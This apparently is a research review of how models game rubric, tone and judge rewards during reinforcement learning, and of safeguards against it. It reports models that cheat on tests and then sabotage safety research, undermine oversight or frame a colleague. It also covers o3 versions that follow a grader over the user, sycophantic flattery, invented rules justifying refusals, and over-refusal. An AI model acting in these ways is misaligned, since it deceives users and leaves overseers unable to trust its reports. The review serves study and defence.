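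Only one experiment here tested how an empathy reward affects factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the PERM reward and a different judge. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for general knowledge and for honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points. Most other scores barely moved. The fall in honesty amounts to seven or eight questions out of 125, and the general-knowledge test required an exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. The researchers did only one run and had no neutral-reward run for comparison, so by their own standard the experiment can't show that empathy caused the declines. PERM's bystander judge factors in accuracy but has no reference answers to check against.

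### No label on the prompt or the reply

The right tone depends on who is asking and what that person wants. Refusal can be checked against prompt labels and factual honesty against answer keys, but a reward for tone has neither. Even the emotion-recognition model that learned to list synonyms could be checked against human labels.

Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences, such as expressions of despair, to medical questions. The untrained Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Those replies counted as wrong under the answer key, but some of them might have been better than an answer if a real person had written the message.

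Shi and colleagues found that raters used the five-point empathy scale very differently but mostly agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. Agreement on these comparisons is most of what GRPO requires. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human ranking in 78% and 80% of pairs. An older automatic measure of warmth matched it in only 31%, so a policy rewarded with that measure would tend to become less empathetic. (Ibrahim and colleagues used this measure to track their training, but also had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer.) Even a perfect ranking would not determine how much empathy a reply should have, since a user who wants a phone number may want none.

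### Why a bad tone may cost less

Failures of tone are often easier to tolerate than failures of refusal or honesty. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer false or help anyone do harm. Users can also notice a strange tone without specialist knowledge, while a patient may not recognize a false medical claim. Users and employees reported the goblins, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update three days after completing its release.

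Rewarding tone does more harm when tone affects what a reply says. A warm reply that agrees with a false belief contains a factual error, and encouragement can push someone toward a bad decision. OpenAI's concerns about the GPT-4o update included mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, and it said it had not focused enough on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many of them. Users are also less likely to report flattery than mentions of goblins, because many of them enjoy being flattered.

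## Does gaming a harmless checker make a model worse elsewhere?

Padding and odd wording are a nuisance in the tasks where a checker rewarded them, but learning to game the checker becomes a safety problem if it also makes a model more willing to deceive or harm people elsewhere. Researchers call this wider change emergent misalignment. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models that learned to cheat on programming tests sometimes behaved worse in unrelated situations, but the effect varied greatly between models. Two research groups prevented most of it by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, while a third saw no clear benefit from doing this. No known study has looked for emergent misalignment after training with a rubric or a reward for tone.

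### When little is at stake

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on replies that gamed low-stakes tasks. According to a survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, the models then gamed new tasks too, and in some cases also misbehaved in broader ways. The models learned by imitating gamed replies, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model discovers gaming through a reward.

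The survey also describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on a series of tasks progressively easier to exploit in serious ways. Succeeding at the mild forms of gaming made the models more likely to use the later forms, including some they had never practiced.

Gaming of this kind can look innocent. In a multiple-choice question from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a student plans to judge the model's advice on a research paper by how many relevant references it leads to. The answer that games this measure is to include as many references as possible, whether or not they support anything.

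Chen and colleagues used such questions to measure 16 kinds of failure in 17 models, which they trained by imitation on 32 datasets, some flawed and some harmless. In about 22% of the test cases, the failure being measured became significantly more common after training. That figure includes cases where the data demonstrated that same failure, so it isn't the rate at which gaming spreads. Still, it suggests that flawed data often has limited effects.

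Reading the data is a poor way to tell which datasets will cause problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 predicted the outcomes about as accurately as a coin flip. The best method was right about 70% of the time. It used an AI agent to search each dataset for corrupting patterns and a simple statistical model to combine the agent's ratings with other information.

### Cheating on programming tests

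In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, and told the models about loopholes in the tests, either in the prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents. The models that learned to cheat later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and tried to undermine oversight, although the training had rewarded none of this.

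Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. A team at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The team trained four models on public programming problems and ran six misconduct tests adapted from Anthropic's.

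In one of these tests, the framing test, the model works as a trading assistant. It learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. The table gives the highest average score reported for each model and set-up, along with that run's result on the framing test.

| Model | Source of knowledge about loopholes | Misconduct, average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
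|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |

When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the misconduct was inconsistent. In the run with the highest average, the framing test accounted for more than four-fifths of the score. Misconduct by the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, barely changed in the prompted runs and fell in another set-up. Training on the documents also raised misconduct in two models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain the whole increase.

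These percentages are low partly because the judge counted only clear malice, such as deliberate harm or strategic deception. They are also similar to the effect of training a model to write insecure code, a much more blatant intervention and the standard way to produce emergent misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues trained OLMo-3 32B this way, its average rose by about four points.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The study used 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors, so the model had to cheat to pass. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly every time, and its misconduct scores rose as the cheating appeared. The scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. The comparison supports a causal link, but it covers one model and one set of tasks, and a language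 model judged the misconduct.

### What changes when cheating is allowed

Anthropic's researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the unwanted behavior as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer misbehaved elsewhere. Of the remedies they tested, this one prevented the wider misbehavior most reliably.

Jose and Stastny got the same result by adding the instruction that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts cheated but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward and the cheating were the same with or without the instruction, so what the model learned about itself must have depended on how the prompt presented the cheating. A common explanation is that a model that cheats against its developer's wishes learns to act like an untrustworthy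 assistant, while one that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

The UK team did not reproduce this benefit. On the two tests that showed the most misconduct, including the framing test, models trained with permissive prompts had the highest rates. But the team tried each prompt in only one run, on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a KL penalty that they later suspected of reducing misconduct. Their result is a reason to doubt that the method works on every model, but it is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's repeated runs.

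Permission to cheat may also need to be present during reinforcement learning itself. Jose and Stastny tried to instill the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model's answers then favored cheating, even when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without this preparation. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before reinforcement learning. Even so, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how training on cheating would change its behavior.

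Misconduct can also disappear from ordinary tests but remain in situations that resemble training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in a code-like format.

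They found a similar pattern with inoculation prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that told it to do so. When it trained on answers it had written itself, the setup closest to reinforcement learning, it later behaved well under harmless prompts. But under the original training prompt, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% when it trained on another model's answers.

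These experiments used imitation rather than rewards, but they suggest that if a developer rewards a personality only when certain instructions are in the prompt, as OpenAI did with Nerdy, tests for misconduct should include those instructions.

### The user or the grader?

Gaming could also change a model without making it malicious. The model might learn to work out what its checker rewards and provide that, regardless of what the user asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

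In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's summary for OpenAI, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement. When the user and the grader want the same thing, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a loyal one. If a prompt states that they disagree, a capable model may recognize a test and choose the answer that looks best. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed through training. They made two copies of it and trained each on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the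 two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is how often the first copy shows the behavior and p₂ is how often the second one does. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap. Reversing both preferences matters because a single set of documents could make a behavior more common just by mentioning it often.

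In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader's.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
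| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. Its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, so a developer who saw only the 91% result might wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

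The same trend appeared in questions of coding style, where nothing ethical was at stake. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

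Gaming may strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. The average grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but rose far less in Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

But a model can game a checker without representing the checker at all. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests. Similarly, a policy that adds the same disclaimer to every medical answer could be following a habit that happened to earn a reward. Measuring the grader gap before and after rubric training would help distinguish such a habit from a general tendency to seek the judge's approval.

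### Evidence from a judge's reward

Outside programming, the closest test of whether gaming spreads is a study of abstention by Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using language models as judges, and then examined which of the judges' errors affected the models' responses to new questions.

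Gaming the judge on training questions mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

Errors about a whole category spread much further. Before training, the Llama model could name the capitals of 187 former states on the researchers' list. Its 750 training questions included 12 about other former states that it answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the states where it had been saying it, so it had learned to say "I don't know" without forgetting the answers.

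In a separate experiment, the researchers set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left the rest of the reward unchanged. Accepting all 12 led the model to decline 5% of the questions about former-state capitals, and rejecting all 12 led it to decline 90%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

Habits in the form of a reply spread most consistently. When the reward favored long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Mentions of goblins similarly spread to conversations outside the Nerdy personality. A model can apply a habit of length or wording to any question, but an error about one fact doesn't carry over to unrelated questions.

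Padding and stock phrases are therefore likely to spread beyond the prompts that rewarded them. Yue and Vance did not test whether misconduct spreads too. They looked for lost categories in a refusal task, but the result was inconclusive because the judges' errors were not concentrated in any category.

### Which kinds of gaming carry the most risk?

In the UK team's main prompted experiment, the prompt described the loopholes in the programming tests and told the model not to use them, so cheating meant disobeying. But a policy that pads an answer to satisfy a rubric breaks no instruction, and it may have no way to tell that the developer wanted something shorter. If emergent misalignment depends on the model treating its own behavior as wrong, as the inoculation results suggest, padding and stock refusals should carry little risk.

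By the same reasoning, false claims are more worrying. A model that says it has met every criterion when it hasn't, or invents a rule to justify a refusal, is being rewarded for saying something untrue. In earlier experiments, policies learned both habits from ordinary judges, without training on examples of misconduct. Nobody has yet shown that these habits lead to dishonesty in unrelated tasks.

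Tone could be somewhat risky even when nothing in the training data is false or harmful. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other subjects. Afterwards, 15.9% of its answers to a standard set of unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, had a notably smaller effect. The pattern also appeared in a Qwen model.

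A reader objected that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers rather than malicious ones, and the test questions may not distinguish the two. Woodruff also trained the model by imitation rather than with a reward. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a strange personality affects only style.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model with the same rubric, one with a judge that can be gamed and one with a judge that can't, and then giving both the misconduct tests used in the programming studies. They could train such pairs in CHERRL, an environment in which Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge.

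## Which safeguards reduce gaming, and by how much?

Developers can fix a rubric before training, or change how training uses it. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 reduced gaming or improved the final model, but much of the problem remained with each. In the experiment that tracked gaming most closely, stopping training at the right moment would have preserved more quality than the safeguard did. None of the five studies trained a policy for refusal, honesty or tone.

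### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can search for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only that the reply names Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method runs up to seven rounds for each prompt. In each round, an attacker model reads the prompt and the rubric, writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and names the defect. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is real and serious. The judge isn't shown the rubric, so the rubric's omissions can't influence its verdict. If the judge confirms the defect, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it. The change is kept only if the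 answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves. The process ends early after three rounds in a row without a change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%.

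The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 real chat prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model's replies with those of a fixed rival. Training with repaired rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 27.7% to 39.6%. Adjusted for reply length, the win rate rose only from 28.9% to 33.6%. Training with unrepaired rubrics gave an adjusted win rate of 30.2%, so repair added 3.4 points. Repair added 6.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and 0.7 for a newer one. This is indirect evidence about gaming, because the study did not compare the training judge with a stronger judge during training.

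A policy could still exploit any defect that the quality judge fails to recognize. The same model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so it probably misses the same defects in each role. An attack also counts as successful only if the answer gets full marks. A padded answer that meets eight of ten criteria would not count, but it could still outscore the rest of its group and do harm in training.

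### Auditing a rubric that covers every prompt

RubricArmor writes a separate rubric for each prompt, but a developer's rules for refusals or tone usually apply to all prompts, and one flaw in them can affect a whole training run. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests reusable rubrics as measuring instruments. It checks whether each criterion is clear and covers one thing, whether different judges give the same scores, whether the scores predict which replies people prefer, and how easily deliberate cheating can fool the judge.

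To measure the last of these, an attacker model makes 500 attempts per criterion to write a reply that scores well on the criterion but violates its purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the reply at least 7 out of 10 and a verifier classifies it as an exploit. The verifier sees neither the score nor the attacker's strategy.

Attacks on rubrics derived from human preferences succeeded 46.4% of the time. A repair model edited the criteria, for example by capping the score or listing things not to reward. This cut the success rate to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges, and to 29.9% when the researchers let agreement fall further. These figures are rough, since human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifier flagged.

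High agreement between judges did not reliably prevent gaming. On rubrics from one rival method, agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet 52% of attacks succeeded. On rubrics from another method, agreement was 0.32 and 30% of attacks succeeded, perhaps partly because the criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset.

Making the rubric harder to fool didn't improve the judge's accuracy at predicting human preferences, which stayed at about 65%. When the researchers instead kept only criteria that people's choices supported, accuracy rose to 68.6%, but 43.2% of attacks still succeeded. A developer would therefore need to measure both accuracy and resistance to attacks.

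Roy and colleagues did not use any of these rubrics as a training reward, so the rubrics' effect on a policy is unknown. They also excluded rules that should override people's preferences, such as safety limits, and such rules make up much of a refusal rubric.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a new random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. It doesn't change the wording of the criteria, and within each step it scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria.

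Scoring every reply in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric keeps the comparison fair. Suppose two identical replies each meet only the first three of six equally weighted criteria. If training scored one reply on the first three and the other on the last three, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other.

The intended effect is to make templates less reliable. A tidy bulleted summary, for example, earns credit only at steps that keep the "well-organized" criterion. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and dₖ the reply's mark on it minus the group's average mark. If training drops each criterion with probability f, the reply's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales it, has

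average = (1 − f) × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_Kd_K)

variance = f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + w_K²d_K²)

Suppose one reply leads by 4 points on a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2. But the first reply's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in 14 cases out of 16. Dropout thus makes a trick that depends on one criterion less reliable, but its average lead still matches that of the broader improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a template that satisfies many criteria at once, or against a judge that is lenient about everything.

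To measure gaming, the researchers graded answers to new medical and science questions every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's.

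| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Later reference score | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

In science, dropping half the criteria raised the later reference score by 7 points and narrowed the gap by nearly 8. In medicine, both effects were about 2 points. Late in the science run that kept all the criteria, every reply reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

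Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The best science score without dropout was about 10 points higher than the later average with dropout, so saving the model at its peak would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of stopping, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

The medical gains may also be noise. The researchers ran the medical training with 50% dropout twice on a 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Nearly all the other results, including the larger gains in science, come from single runs.

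Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and training drops each independently 50% of the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the later reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two repeated runs, and the earlier block run scored 1.1 points lower than the stronger one.

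Too much dropout does harm, as a 60% dropout rate gave a slightly lower medical score than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies in a group scored even lower, possibly because those are the criteria a policy is most likely to be gaming.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

A fixed rubric can't penalize a trick that nobody has seen yet. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. The current policy answers the same prompt as a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to that prompt's rubric. One added criterion required that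 the response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The researchers justify the method with a bound. Suppose an ideal rubric contains everything in the real one plus some missing criteria with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. The error in the direction of the training update is then at most

C × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

where C depends on the policy but not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The bound offers no protection against adding a wrong one.

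The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Rubric | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparison with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

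The fixed rubric's 16-point gain disappears after adjustment for length, as expected if the policy had mostly learned to write more. The new criteria raised the adjusted rate by 2 to 4 points. A fixed list of general requirements did almost as well on this measure and needs no comparisons during training, although the new criteria did better on the study's other tests.

The choice of comparison model affects what a policy could still exploit. A habit that grows slowly, like ChatGPT's goblins, barely changes from one step to the next, so the previous policy is a poor comparison for detecting it. Comparing with the starting model would make the habit obvious, but o3-mini might mistake it for an improvement. Its instructions tell it to give each new criterion a positive weight, so it could then reward the habit. Shan and Shao warn more generally that updating a rubric and a policy together can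 create feedback loops, let the criteria drift, and make training depend heavily on the evaluator.

### Avoiding fragile rewards

The remaining method changes the training algorithm rather than the checker. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a gamed reward is often fragile. A reply may earn a high score through a trick such as odd formatting but lose it after small changes, whereas a good answer stays good when reworded.

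The gradient measures how quickly the reward would change if training changed each of the model's internal numbers slightly. If J is the average reward and ∇J its gradient, the method maximizes

J − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where ‖∇J‖ is the gradient's size and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favors policies whose reward doesn't depend on precise settings. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm takes a tiny step along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference.

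The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math with a weak 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The table gives the share of test problems solved. For comparison, the last column gives results from training with an exact check of the answer.

| Training | 0.5B, weak judge | 1.5B, weak judge | 1.5B, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
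| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Although the weak judge was given the correct answer, policies trained without a penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage. The ordinary KL penalty also helped the larger model considerably, although it did not improve the trade-off for Gao and colleagues. Each result for the larger model comes from one run.

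The gradient also grew as the gaming began, so its size could serve as a warning that doesn't require a judge. However, Ackermann and colleagues note that the method could favor a wrong answer whose reward is stable, and that the warning would then fail. They did not see this in their experiments, but it seems more likely for the behaviors without ground truth, where a bad reply can earn a stable reward. A stock refusal satisfies a phrase matcher, and a stock disclaimer satisfies most rubric judges, whatever else the reply contains.

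### What the safeguards cost and where researchers tried them

| Safeguard | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | General chat, with a further test on medical questions |
| PReMISE | 500 attacks per criterion, plus repairs | Human preference data, with no policy training |
| Rubric dropout | No extra judge calls | Medicine and science |
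| New criteria during training | Eight comparisons per prompt at each step, plus merging | General instructions, science and math |
| Gradient penalty | About 0.09 seconds per update, when writing the replies takes 7.4 | Math, summarization and general instructions |

On RubricArmor's safety test set, repair raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.6%, the smallest of the nine gains. This is the closest result here to a test of refusal, but it concerns ranking finished answers, not training a policy.

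These methods act at different points, so a developer could combine several, but none of these studies measured the effect of doing so. A stronger training judge is the most direct remedy for undeserved credit, and regrading with quotations exposes empty claims. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are likely to reduce over-refusal more than any change to a general rubric would.

### A check that a small team can run

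Suppose a team wants to train a customer-service model with a ten-item rubric for considerate replies. It first sets aside 200 prompts, including some unlike the training prompts, and writes a few bad replies by hand, such as pure flattery, a string of disclaimers, and a claim to have met every criterion. If any of these bad replies outscores a plain, helpful one, the team fixes the rubric before training.

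Every 50 steps, the team saves the model, has it answer the same 200 prompts, and takes four measurements:

1. A held-out judge from another developer applies the rubric to the replies. The team watches how the gap between the two judges changes and ignores its size, because a consistently harsher judge produces a constant gap.
2. The held-out judge compares each reply with the starting model's reply, without the rubric and in both orders. With 200 prompts, the win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points. Two people also read 30 of the pairs, since a policy can learn to fool a strong judge.
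3. A program records the median length and the share of replies that reach the length limit. As a control, the team asks the starting model for more detailed answers and checks whether that alone gives the same rubric gain.
4. Another program counts how many replies contain each word and each sequence of three to five words. It lists the 20 with the largest increase since the start, and a person decides which are harmless. This would reveal a stock opening or a favorite metaphor, but not a habit that the model words differently each time. Comparing early and late replies, by eye or with a detection agent, can catch those.

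The team also decides in advance to stop training if the held-out judge's score is below its best at two checks in a row, or if the new model wins fewer than 43% of the comparisons. It will then keep the best-scoring saved model. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge | Wins without rubric | Median words | Replies with "I completely understand" |
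|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 47 | – | 140 | 2% |
| 50 | 61 | 54 | 58% | 150 | 4% |
| 100 | 69 | 60 | 66% | 165 | 9% |
| 150 | 76 | 59 | 60% | 230 | 31% |
| 200 | 82 | 56 | 47% | 340 | 58% |

At step 150, the held-out judge's score is one point below its best, which could be chance. The team stops the run after a second low score at step 200 and keeps the model from step 100. With only the training judge's score, the team would have kept the model from step 200, which is twice as wordy and opens more than half its replies with the same phrase.

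The check is affordable because it samples few replies. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Yang and colleagues scored 1,024 replies at each training step. Grading 200 replies every 50 steps averages 4 per step, which would add about 8% to the judging cost at 20 times the price per reply. The comparisons without a rubric cost more because the judge reads two replies twice. A team with little money could run them only on the model it plans to keep. Measuring the size of the gradient and the self-internalization gap requires no judge.

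A model chosen for having the highest score will look slightly better than it is, so the team should test it once more on fresh prompts. If the team then wants to train for longer, it can read the replies on which the two judges disagree most, rewrite the criteria behind those disagreements, and resume from step 100. The checks have to continue throughout training because some gaming, such as self-praise, can begin late.
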